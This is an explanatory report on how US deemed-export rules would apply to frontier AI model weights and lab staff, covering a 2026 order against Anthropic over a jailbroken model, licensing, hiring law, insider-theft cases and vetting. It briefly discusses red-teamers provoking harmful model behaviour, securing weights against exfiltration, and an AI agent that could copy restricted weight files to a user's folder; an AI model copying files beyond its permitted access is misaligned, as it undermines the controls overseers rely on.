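| Uses the model through a chat tool as a salesperson at Anthropic | Answers | Probably not, for the same reasons as a customer |

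### Employees who can reach the weights

The government's case was strongest for the engineer in the fourth row. Rozenshtein calls the weights "the actual technology item itself", and the *Harvard Law Review* essay also accepts that access to them is probably a release. It is still unclear whether weights meet the EAR's definition of technology, but giving an engineer the file at least transfers what the government wants to protect.

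BIS could have sent an is-informed letter that required licences for releasing the weights to particular employees with ties to a foreign military, without restricting customers. It would not have needed a control list entry, because such letters can also cover EAR99 items, which are not on the list. That letter would have fitted both the release rule and § 744.22 far better than the one Lutnick sent.

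The order might still have done harm. Rozenshtein warned that barring foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak, and would make it hard for US labs to recruit abroad. According to Just Security's article on vetting, The Information reported that the letter revived fears across the industry of a crackdown on foreign researchers. Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order.

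### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court, but one of its customers, a San Jose company called Legion LegalTech that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Some of Legion's developers were Canadians working in Canada, and the company claimed that losing Fable 5 was doing it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. It asked the court to set the letter aside, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA.

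The company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company. The court never decided any of the legal questions.

Legion's case might not have decided the most important question for foreign staff. Its developers were in Canada, so their access raised the question of whether using a model from abroad is an export. Access by a foreign employee in California raises a different question, about deemed exports. Legion also faced a procedural obstacle, because ECRA exempts most actions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies. Legion would probably have had to show that Commerce lacked the power to send the letter, not just that the decision was unreasonable.

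Legion had a good case on the narrower question of whether a customer who prompts a model has received it. The wording of the release rule, BIS's past statements and the pending bill in Congress all support its position. The government's best reply would have been that courts usually give the executive wide latitude on national security. Dilyn Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, also argues more broadly that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is just the kind of capability they exist to govern. That argument mainly concerns whether the EAR can cover a model, and it leaves the question about prompting open.

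Other laws might have supported a restriction on access. The Treasury Department already bars some cloud services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main statute behind US sanctions. That statute covers more kinds of dealings than ECRA does, but it protects "informational materials", which raises free speech questions about a model's answers.

### Will the government do it again?

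Officials have kept the option open. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next lab cooperate with a voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the executive order.

In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He said that Anthropic had become subject to them within two hours of refusing to withdraw a jailbroken model.

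Section 744.22(b) requires an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence, and in a future case a company could cite Michael's remarks as evidence that the government's real aim was to punish a refusal. Phillips-Robins made a similar objection in June, when he wrote that export laws are "not a roving license to ban unsafe products".

By mid-October 2026, no similar letter to another AI developer had become public. This is only weak evidence that BIS has sent none, because the letters are private and the first Anthropic letter became known only through the company's announcement and leaks to the press. BIS has not published a general control on AI models either. Mayer Brown's lawyers had suggested that it could use ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items that BIS has not yet classified, so that every developer would at least know which abilities concern the government. In November,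 BIS instead issued a rule that removed the only control list entry for model weights.

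## How would a frontier lab apply the rule to its own staff and contractors?

A lab would need a licence for each foreign person in the United States to whom it released closed model weights if BIS controlled those weights again, required a licence for every country, and left out the exclusion for permanent employees that it adopted in 2025. The number of licences would depend mainly on how the lab arranged access to the weights, since most people who work on a model don't need a copy of them.

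No deemed export control on model weights exists now, because the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the entry for them in November 2026. The June 2026 order came closest to one, since it covered Anthropic's foreign staff as well as its customers.

### What each person touches

This section assumes that weights count as technology and that each person below is an Indian citizen on a temporary visa with no other nationality or residency. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, the lab has to ask whether an inspection "reveals" the technology to that person, or whether someone passes it on orally or in writing. The person's job title and type of contract make no difference.

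A researcher who copies the weights to another machine receives the whole controlled item, so the lab should treat this as a release. It should get the licence before giving the researcher permission to copy. BIS does not count unused access, so the lab could in theory wait until the researcher first opens the file, but researchers usually have this permission because their jobs require it. The lab should treat fine-tuned or compressed versions of the model the same way. A small add-on file that holds only the changes from fine-tuning is a harder case, because it is useless without the original.

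Many researchers only run experiments. They send code to a system that loads the model and get back scores, charts and text samples. They learn how the model behaves, as a customer does, and probably receive no release. But if the system runs any code they write, that code could also save the weights to their own folder. The researchers would then have caused a release to themselves, which requires authorisation under § 734.15(b). Researchers who study a model's internals come closer to receiving a release, since they may display parts of the weights on screen. BIS's old entry covered a model's "parameters" and set no minimum number, so a cautious lab would get licences for these researchers too.

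A cluster engineer may have administrator rights over every disk in the building. An engineer without the encryption keys can replace a drive or move an encrypted file without learning its contents. If the engineer has the keys, a release occurs only when they open a file. The lab can withhold the keys, apply for a licence, or rely on its records to show that the engineer never opened one.

A contract red-teamer (someone the lab pays to provoke harmful behaviour from a model) usually works through an interface and sees only the model's answers. This access is probably not a release of the model, even if the lab has switched off its safeguards, although an answer may itself contain controlled technology. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that deemed exports could extend to foreign contractors who use a controlled model "directly or indirectly". That advice was sensible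 for an order that Commerce meant to cover access, but it would be overcautious for an ordinary control on weights.

An outside evaluator who uses the same interface is in the same position as the red-teamer. Some tests require the weights themselves, such as retraining a model to see whether it has hidden abilities. Giving the weights to an American organisation inside the United States is not an export. But if that organisation then shows them to an Indian employee, it makes a deemed export and needs its own licence. A foreign institute is itself a foreign person, so the lab would need a licence before giving it the weights.

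The rule applies equally to interns, but a summer internship could end before BIS decides on a license. The simplest course is to give foreign interns work that needs only the interface.

If a US citizen working abroad downloads the weights to a laptop in Paris, the lab has exported them to France, which requires a licence unless an exception applies. If an Indian employee opens the file there, the lab may also have made a deemed reexport to India. Permanent residency can change the result. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, an Indian citizen with British permanent residency visits Germany, and a release to that person there is treated as a release to the United Kingdom. An employee in Paris who only runs experiments on servers in the United States probably receives no export, as long as the results do not include the weights.

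### Finding out who is a foreign person

The lab first has to decide which of its files the control covers. It would list every stored version of each model, check each against the control's threshold, and classify its training code and chip documents separately. Then it can identify the jobs that involve controlled files. It needs to know people's nationalities only for those jobs.

A lab that asks about nationality must also comply with discrimination law. Section 1324b of title 8 of the US Code, part of the Immigration and Nationality Act, bars employers from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring, firing and recruitment. It protects US citizens and nationals, refugees, people with asylum and most green-card holders. The EAR takes the term "protected individual" from this section, so everyone the section protects from citizenship discrimination can see controlled technology without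 a licence, and an employer can comply with both laws. Employers risk violating section 1324b when they try to simplify export compliance by hiring only citizens or demanding extra documents from everyone else.

The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) explains how to check. An employer may ask for proof of citizenship or immigration status if the job involves controlled items, and should say that it is asking in order to find out whether it needs export authorisation. It should keep this check apart from Form I-9, which employers use to confirm that a new employee may work in the United States. On Form I-9 the worker chooses which of the accepted documents to show, and some of those do not reveal citizenship. An employer should not:

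- state in an advert that export rules require a particular citizenship or immigration status;
- run the export check on people whose jobs involve no controlled items;
- ask for particular Form I-9 documents in order to settle the export question;
- file the export documents with the Form I-9 or write export notes on it.

A lab could follow this advice by asking two questions. The first would ask whether the person is a U.S. citizen or national, a green-card holder, a refugee or someone with asylum, without asking which one applies. If the answer is yes, the lab checks one suitable document and stops. Only people who answer no would get the second question, which asks for their citizenships and residencies, with dates, so that the lab can work out which country counts under the rule.

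Section 1324b does not protect people on temporary visas from discrimination by citizenship status. A lab might therefore be able to turn down a visa holder to avoid applying for a licence, although the Justice Department advises employers not to use the EAR as a reason to limit jobs by citizenship. Turning down only Chinese candidates would carry a further risk, because other federal law bars large employers from discriminating by national origin.

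### What employers have paid

Honda Aircraft paid $44,626 in 2019 after the Justice Department found that it had misunderstood the export rules and published at least 25 job adverts limited to US citizens or, in some cases, to citizens and green-card holders. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023. According to the Justice Department, it had combined its export check with its check on permission to work, and had required green-card holders to show a foreign passport as a condition of employment. The export check did not require those passports, because green-card holders need no licence whatever passport they hold.

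In the best-known case, the Justice Department sued the rocket company SpaceX in August 2023, alleging that from at least September 2018 to May 2022 it had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and refused to hire them. SpaceX had said in job adverts that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and green-card holders. A federal court in Texas halted the case in November 2023. The government dropped it permanently in February 2025, according to *Order Confirming Dismissal* (2025) from OCAHO, the office that hears these complaints. SpaceX had not yet filed an answer, and no judge ruled on whether it had broken the law.

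The Justice Department still handles cases that involve export controls. Its *IER Letters of Resolutions FY 2026* summarises two from early 2026. In one, a manufacturing and distribution company in Miami agreed to correct its incomplete descriptions of who counts as a US person. In the other, a staffing company agreed to train its staff with the department's export control fact sheet. Neither summary mentions a penalty.

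The larger recent penalties are for the opposite preference. In April 2026 the Justice Department announced that Compunnel would pay a $255,420 penalty and $58,000 in back pay, after some of its adverts excluded citizens and green-card holders in favour of people on temporary visas. An earlier settlement, over similar wording written by an AI tool, was the eighth since the department relaunched its campaign against such adverts in 2025. A lab that recruits heavily abroad could break the same law by favouring either group. The payments are small for a frontier lab, but the settlements have also brought government monitoring and changes to hiring policy.

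### The technology control plan

A technology control plan sets out in writing how a company keeps controlled technology from people who are not authorised to see it. The Bureau of Industry and Security looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. A lab has to put more effort into information security than a factory, which might rely mostly on locked rooms and badges.

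The lab would store weights separately from code and experimental results, encrypt them, and give the keys to a small group. Other researchers would send their jobs to a service that loads the model and returns only results. The lab could also limit how much data leaves that service. A model with 500 billion weights takes up about a terabyte at two bytes per weight. At a limit of one gigabyte a day, someone would need almost three years to copy it out. Compression or several people working together could shorten that, so the lab would still have to watch for unusual transfers.

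The lab would also record who opened each weights file, when, and whether they copied it. These records are useful for security, but they also have legal value because BIS distinguishes between having access and using it. Without a log, the lab cannot show whether someone with access used it. An AI agent that works for a foreign employee should have the same access limits as that employee, because it could otherwise copy a restricted file into a folder the employee can read.

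Just Security recommends vetting staff by individual risk rather than nationality, which would let labs keep recruiting abroad. Such vetting would not remove a legal requirement for a licence, but it could help persuade BIS to grant one.

The lab has to update the plan when an employee's legal status or role changes. An employee may get a green card, take a new citizenship or let a visa expire, and any of these can change whether the lab needs a licence. Moving to a team that handles weights can also change this immediately.

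### Applying for a licence

For each person, the lab uploads their passport, visa, work authorisation and résumé, along with its own technology control plan and a letter of explanation. The form requires a dollar value for the technology, but the Bureau of Industry and Security accepts a nominal $1.

Most of the work is in writing the letter. It gives the technology's ECCN, the exact location and form of the release, and whether comparable technology is available abroad. It also describes what the person will do with the technology and what the company expects to gain. Because "for research purposes" is too vague, a lab would have to write something closer to "will retrain the model to test whether its safeguards survive, using the weights on servers at this address".

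The letter also has to define the scope of the technology, which is difficult for a company that trains new models every few months. If the licence covers one named model, the lab may need another licence for that model's successor. A broader description would mean fewer applications, but BIS might be more cautious about approving it.

The résumé covers education, jobs, research, publications and military service, including compulsory service. The applicant must explain any gap in work or study. A student doing practical training, a form of work allowed under a student visa, must also show that the training is authorised.

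Under an approved licence, the employee signs a statement that they understand the conditions and will not pass the technology on without authorisation. Once a year, the lab reports any change in the person's immigration status or employment, including why they left and where they went, if it knows. The reports stop when the person gets a green card or leaves. BIS warns that employers often report "no change" after a visa has expired, which can itself lead to a breach of the licence conditions.

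### The visa form

Before some foreign staff can start work, the lab has to determine whether it needs an export licence for them. Employers use Form I-129 to petition the immigration service for several kinds of temporary worker. Part 6 of the form applies to H-1B visas, the related visas for citizens of Chile and Singapore, L-1 visas for transfers within a company, and O-1A visas for people of extraordinary ability in fields such as science. The employer certifies that it has reviewed the EAR and the arms-export regulations. It also states either that it needs no licence to release technology to the worker, or that it needs one and will keep the worker away from the technology until the licence is granted.

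An employer does not need to have the licence when it completes the form, so a lab can bring someone in and give them other work while BIS decides. But the lab must already know which files the job involves and how it classifies them. If a manager later moves the employee to a team that handles weights, the answer on the form may no longer be correct, and the lab would then need a licence even though nobody had filed a new visa form.

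The certification also misses students on practical training and visiting scholars on J-1 visas, who do not go through Part 6 even though the deemed export rule covers them. *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* (Upadhyay, 2026), a client alert from the law firm Buchalter, includes both groups in a warning to technology and AI employers that export compliance is no longer separate from immigration strategy.

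### The September 2024 precedent

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already had to decide how to treat foreign staff working on a technology when it controls that technology. Its *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), which took effect on 6 September 2024, required licences worldwide for certain quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and metal 3D printers, along with related technology, and for the technology used to develop or produce chips with gate-all-around transistors. But the rule removed most of the effect on people working in the United States. In *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items* (2024), the law firm Arnold & Porter expected "limited immediate impact" on deemed exports.

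The exemption for employees and contractors who already had their jobs on 6 September included recent hires, but not anyone on the Entity List or BIS's other lists of restricted parties. BIS's introduction to the rule describes the exempt staff as people who "already have access" to the technology, but the regulation requires only that they had the job on that date. Someone who first got access by changing teams a month later would therefore qualify under the regulation, but perhaps not under the introduction.

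For gate-all-around technology, existing staff from countries in groups D:1 and D:5, which include China, come under the separate general licence instead. Their employer must send BIS a report by 1 February each year describing the technology, the parties involved and the end product. When one of these employees leaves, the employer must tell BIS within 30 days the person's name and, if known, whether they are going to a D:1 or D:5 country. It must also report a move to another US employer. It must keep records, and it may not use the licence for certain parts and equipment that it makes at the direction of a company based in a D:1 or D:5 country.

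A Chinese engineer hired after the cut-off needs an individual licence. The application would probably fail, because BIS reviews exports of this technology to China under a presumption of denial and takes that policy into account when it reviews deemed exports. An Indian engineer hired on the same day would need no licence under these controls. It is unclear from the rule whether existing Chinese staff keep their exemption if they change employers. A cautious new employer would assume they lose it, which ties these staff to the company they worked for in September 2024.

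Quantum companies got better terms because their general licence has no cut-off date, so it covers future hires from China as well. BIS explained that temporary residents receive more than half of the quantum-related degrees awarded in the United States, and that losing staff from D:1 and D:5 countries would be "devastating" to progress. In return, the employer's annual report must include everything about each person that a licence application would contain, so the company avoids the wait but still does most of the paperwork. BIS can still require a licence for an individual if a report worries it, and it asked for comments on what would happen if it withdrew the general licence.

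Metal 3D printing got no general licence because BIS lacked "comparable information" about that industry. BIS's different treatment of the three technologies therefore reflects what it knew about each workforce as well as the danger of each technology. AI labs would have good reason to send BIS figures on their own staff before it writes a rule.

The precedent only partly fits AI weights. BIS trusted chip companies partly because they already protect valuable secrets by restricting access, vetting employees and using nondisclosure agreements, and AI labs have the same incentive. But a departing employee who takes a weights file needs only enough chips to run it, while using knowledge of a transistor requires a factory. A report due in February would also do little about a file copied the previous spring.

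### How many licences would a lab need?

Take a lab with 1,000 technical staff, all of them permanent employees in the United States. The Institute for Progress' *Strengthening America’s AI Workforce* (2025) states that most people in the country with PhD-level AI skills were born abroad, and Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were born or educated abroad. The share who are foreign persons must be lower, because many have since become citizens or green-card holders. The figures below are assumptions for illustration:

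- 600 staff need no licence because of their status, and 400 are foreign persons, including 100 whose most recent citizenship or permanent residency is in a D:1 or D:5 country;
- 200 staff can copy weights, 100 administer the cluster, 500 only run experiments and 200 only use the interface;
- each of these groups has the same mix of nationalities;
- the lab hires 200 people a year in the same proportions.

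The first table shows how many licences the lab needs if nobody is exempt.

| Roles the lab gets licences for | Staff in those roles | Licences if the control covers all foreign persons | Licences if it covers only D:1 and D:5 nationals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who uses the model | 1,000 | 400 | 100 |
| Everyone except interface users | 800 | 320 | 80 |
| Administrators and people who can copy weights | 300 | 120 | 30 |
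| Only people who can copy weights | 200 | 80 | 20 |
| The same, after the lab cuts this group to 50 | 50 | 20 | 5 |

The June 2026 order resembled the first row. A cautious lab under an ordinary control on weights would probably choose the third, and could move to the fourth by withholding the keys from its administrators. To reach the last row, it would build tools that let 150 more researchers work without copying anything. This takes engineering time and may slow some experiments, but the lab would need only a quarter as many licences as in the fourth row, whichever countries the control covers.

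The figures in the third column depend more on the choice of roles than on the assumed number of foreign persons. If 200 staff were foreign persons instead of 400, the figures would halve, whereas the choice of roles changes them by a factor of twenty.

The lab could avoid licences by choosing only US persons for the group of 50. But it could not legally favour citizens over green-card holders, refugees or people granted asylum, and it would lose any visa holders who know the model best. Choosing people by what their work requires is legally safer and probably better for the research.

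The second table applies each of the exemptions BIS has used, plus a simple one for existing staff, to the 300 people in the third row. With no exemption, ten such labs would file 1,200 applications at the start, compared with the 822 deemed export licences Commerce approved in all of fiscal year 2001.

| Exemption | Licences at the start | Licences for new hires each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 24 |
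| All existing staff | 0 | 24 |
| As for gate-all-around chips in 2024 | 0 | 6, which BIS would probably refuse |
| As for quantum technology in 2024 | 0 | 0, but a yearly report on each D:1 or D:5 national |
| Permanent employees, as in the 2025 rule | 0 | 0 |

Exempting existing staff avoids a sudden stop to the lab's work, but a hiring date is a poor guide to whether someone can be trusted with the weights. The chip version requires fewer licences for new hires but shuts out almost every new recruit from China. The 2025 exclusion is the easiest for labs, but it gives the government no information about who can copy a model.

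The quantum version seems the best starting point for weights. It would give BIS the names and histories of 30 people at this lab, plus up to six more each year, while letting them all keep working. BIS could then require licences for the few cases that worry it. The main weakness of this version is the delay before a yearly report arrives, which BIS could reduce by requiring a report before a new person gets permission to copy the weights.

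## Would limits based on nationality make AI labs more secure?

Limits based on nationality would probably make theft by employees somewhat less likely, but the known cases suggest the gain would be small. A lab can probably achieve more by reducing the number of people, of any nationality, who can copy its weights. The deemed export rule is a particularly poor way to impose limits based on nationality, because it ignores a person's foreign ties once they have a green card.

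### The case for limiting access by nationality

Governments have power over their own citizens that they lack over other people. They can refuse to renew a passport, detain someone who visits home, or threaten the person's parents. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Even a loyal engineer might hand over a secret to protect a relative, and the pressure might begin years after the lab hired them.

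The argument for nationality limits is stronger for model weights, since a thief can copy them quickly and nobody can recall the copies. Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, about 22 months after he started taking confidential files. If he had taken weights, someone could have been running the model for most of that time. Supporters of the limits therefore want to keep people who might come under pressure away from the files, even though most of those people would never steal anything. Nationality is also much easier to check than loyalty.

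The labs take the threat from foreign governments seriously. OpenAI and Anthropic have hired people from US intelligence to counter it (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

Citizenship is only a rough guide to how much pressure a government can apply to someone. A naturalised American whose parents live in Shanghai may be easier to threaten than a Chinese citizen whose whole family has moved to California. The deemed export rule covers only the second person, and only until they get a green card. A lab concerned about threats to relatives would learn more by asking employees where their relatives live than by asking about their citizenship.

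### Linwei Ding at Google

Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information, including trade secrets about Google's AI supercomputing, and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. While at Google, he secretly worked with AI companies in China. Business Today (2026) reports that he founded one of them, Zhisuan, in 2023, and that prosecutors cited documents about replicating and upgrading Google's computing platform for China. He also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government.

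In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft (the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

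The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today reports a fine of $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

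When the Justice Department announced the charges in 2024, it described Ding as a Chinese national living in Newark, California. He may have had a green card, in which case the deemed export rule would not have covered him.

If Ding was on a temporary visa, Google would have needed a licence only for files containing technology that required a licence for export to China. BIS did not introduce its main controls on advanced AI chips until October 2022, five months after Ding began copying the files, and those controls exclude deemed exports. Some of the files might have come under other entries on the export control list.

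Even a licence requirement might not have prevented the theft. Commerce approved nearly all the deemed export applications it decided in 2001, and an approved licence would have let Ding open the files. Google could not have mentioned Zhisuan in an application when Ding began copying, because Zhisuan did not exist yet. A refusal would have stopped him only if Google had then blocked his access to the files.

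For 11 months, a Google employee moved confidential documents to a personal account. Google had a better chance of stopping him by monitoring file transfers than by limiting access based on nationality, because a system that blocked or flagged such transfers would have worked regardless of his nationality.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Executives often discussed unpublished research and business plans there, in meetings Alfozan had no authority to attend. The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes a device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television.

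A former OpenAI engineer has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, and his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027. He is not charged with espionage, and OpenAI found no proof that he took source code or customer data (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

Prosecutors point to the engineer's frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. They also allege that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets that the engineer's wife and son used to leave the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. The engineer's lawyer says that the official is the wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem (凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on The Wall Street Journal).

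Alfozan had a green card, according to the Washington Post story *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026). The deemed export rule therefore did not apply to him, and the June order against Anthropic would not have covered someone like him either. Even without an exemption for green-card holders, a limit on nationals of arms-embargoed countries would not have covered him, because Saudi Arabia is not in Country Group D:5.

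The alleged method also doesn't require access to controlled files, since anyone who can get into an empty meeting room can leave a recorder there. OpenAI's staff found this one about two days after someone installed it, so ordinary physical security limited the damage.

### Cases involving US citizens

Foreign governments also recruit Americans. Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen who managed media partnerships for the Middle East at Twitter, took bribes to pass users' private information to Saudi officials. A jury convicted him on six counts, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent, according to SAN's *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia*. Twitter was not an AI lab, but the case shows that a government can buy help from an employee who is not its citizen.

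Smuggling cases provide weaker evidence about insiders, because smugglers don't have to work for the company whose products they ship. In November 2025, prosecutors charged two US citizens and two Chinese nationals with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China illegally (Justice Department, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, 2025). The ordinary export rules already cover such shipments.

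| Case | Status | Would the deemed export rule have applied? | Would it have prevented the act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google | Chinese national, possibly with a green card | Only if he had no green card, and only to files that needed a licence for China | Only if BIS had refused a licence |
| Alfozan at OpenAI (alleged) | Saudi citizen with a green card | No | No |
| Abouammo at Twitter | US citizen | No | No |
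| Nvidia chip exports (alleged) | Two US citizens and two Chinese nationals | No, because the case concerns shipments of hardware | No |

These cases show that the rule leaves large gaps, but they cannot show how much more likely one nationality is to steal than another. That comparison requires the number of thefts and the number of people with access for each nationality. Prosecutions are a poor measure of thefts because investigators will catch more Chinese employees if they watch them more closely, and companies may dismiss thieves quietly. The number of people with access is also unavailable because the labs do not publish their staff's nationalities.

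### How much of the workforce would the limits affect?

The available figures measure where researchers were born or studied, not whether they are foreign persons. Just Security's article on vetting gives two such figures.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in July 2023 that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based researchers were born or educated abroad. That figure includes Americans who studied abroad, and it cannot be used to calculate the share who are foreign persons.

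MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker covers researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024. It found that 38 percent had studied in China as undergraduates, compared with 29 percent five years before. It also found that 72 percent of AI researchers who were educated in China work at US institutions. The 72 percent figure presumably describes only the conference authors in the sample, since many people who trained in AI in China never publish at these conferences.

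MacroPolo's measure leaves out Chinese citizens who went to college in the United States and includes people of other nationalities who studied in China. Conference authors are also an imperfect guide to frontier labs, which keep much of their work secret. The 72 percent figure shows that many China-educated researchers were working in the United States at one point in time, but a study would have to follow the same people for several years to find out how many stay.

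Despite these problems, the figures suggest that a ban on Chinese nationals would affect a substantial part of the field. Requiring licences only for people who can copy model weights would affect far fewer.

### Would excluded researchers help rival countries?

Opponents of nationality limits argue that researchers whom US labs exclude will take their skills elsewhere. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank, Simon (2026) calls exclusion by nationality "strategic self-harm" that would shrink US research capacity and speed up China's efforts to build its own. Simon would keep education and fundamental research open by default and put safeguards around clearly defined sensitive areas.

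China actively seeks to recruit researchers abroad through its Qiming programme, and has also approached top international researchers with no ties to China. The National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025) describes a workshop at which a speaker said there was evidence that Chinese talent programmes had been effective.

The Federation of American Scientists argues that if the government rejects a research grant proposal because of the applicant's foreign affiliations, the applicant still has the idea and now has a reason to look for money abroad. The applicant may even take the rejection as a sign that the idea is valuable. Similarly, an AI researcher who loses access to a model still knows how the lab trains its models, and a control on weights does not cover that knowledge.

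The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The success of recruitment programmes does not show how many people would leave because they could not open a weights file. Many would accept other work at the same lab, or move to a US company with fewer restrictions or to an allied country. The June order lasted only 18 days, which is too short to show much about its effect on careers. The risk is greatest with a broad ban, which would lead researchers to conclude that they have no future at a US lab.

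Dwoskin and colleagues report that Katrina Mulligan, one of OpenAI's senior national security staff, argued in April 2026 for giving foreign staff a faster route to citizenship. That would help labs keep their researchers. The deemed export rule would also stop applying to those researchers once they became citizens, even if their relatives still lived abroad.

### Vetting people by individual risk

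In July 2026 Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel proposed in Just Security that labs vet their foreign staff individually instead of shutting them out. The depth of the check would depend on how much harm a person's access could do:

- most foreign employees would have only their immigration status checked and their names compared with government lists of restricted parties;
- people who query unreleased models, or test models for dangerous weapons or hacking abilities, would also face questions about their contacts with certain countries;
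- the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would go through the most rigorous checks.

For the contacts review, Khawam and Schnabel borrow a test from the arms-export regulations that covers continuing contact with a country's agents or nationals. It resembles the EAR's screening for "substantive contacts". For the most sensitive jobs, they suggest adapting SEAD-4, the US government's guidelines for granting security clearances, which cover foreign influence and financial vulnerability, among other things. The lab would add a detailed questionnaire and keep checking after granting access.

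The lab would run the process with help from the government. In a memorandum issued a week before the Anthropic letter, the president told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies on security, and listed help with personnel vetting as one option. An agency could keep sensitive intelligence about an employee from the lab and give it only a recommendation.

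A California law on background checks is part of the reason for this arrangement. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must tell that person what the inquiry covers, get their written permission and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that Congress could override such requirements for a defined set of sensitive jobs.

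The proposal includes no appeal, which is a serious omission. An engineer could lose access, and perhaps a career, because of a recommendation whose reasons neither they nor the lab could see. When the government refuses someone a security clearance, it generally gives them a written explanation and a chance to appeal. A vetting scheme that uses the clearance guidelines could include the same protections.

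Vetting would probably have had a better chance than a nationality rule of catching Ding, because ongoing checks look for conduct like his links to Chinese companies and his application to a talent programme. But he kept the affiliations secret, so a questionnaire alone might have missed them.

Vetting might have done less at OpenAI. Alfozan worked on products, so a scheme that ranks people by their access to models might have put him in the group with the lightest checks. The contacts review in the arms-export regulations covers embargoed and other restricted countries, which do not include Saudi Arabia. A review based on the clearance guidelines could have covered ties to any foreign government. Khawam and Schnabel wrote about "foreign-person employees", so a lab that used the legal definition would not have vetted a green-card holder or Abouammo.

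Vetting also needs enough capable staff. After a watchdog criticised understaffing, the Pentagon turned to AI to check the China ties of professors it funds (Sternstein, 2026, *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties*). Experts warned that the software's confusion about research partnerships could hide real espionage unless people make the final judgement. False alarms are also a problem. A researcher who phones her parents in Beijing every week has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, and a careless reviewer could treat that alone as a risk, turning an individual check back into a nationality test.

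Khawam and Schnabel accept that some roles would still need a licence. They also note that the arms-export regulations set a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals, so a lab might have to keep these employees off tests designed to produce weapons information.

### Limiting access for everyone

A lab can also make theft harder without considering who might want to steal. It can let fewer people copy model weights, block large transfers, and require two people to approve any export of the weights. The Security Level 5 Task Force, which is developing a security standard for AI, proposes combining access controls and monitoring with graduated vetting.

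A simple calculation compares excluding people by nationality with reducing the number of people who have access. In the illustrative lab, 200 people can copy weights, and 20 of them are nationals of countries in groups D:1 or D:5. If each of these 20 is *r* times as likely to steal as each of the other 180, excluding the 20 without replacing them reduces expected thefts by a fraction equal to 20*r* / (180 + 20*r*). Cutting the group from 200 to 50 while keeping the same mix of nationalities reduces expected thefts by 75 percent, whatever the value of *r*.

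| How many times as likely to steal (*r*) | Fall in thefts from excluding the 20 | Fall from cutting the group to 50 | Fall from cutting it to 50 and including none of the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 53% | 75% | 87% |
| 27 | 75% | 75% | 93% |

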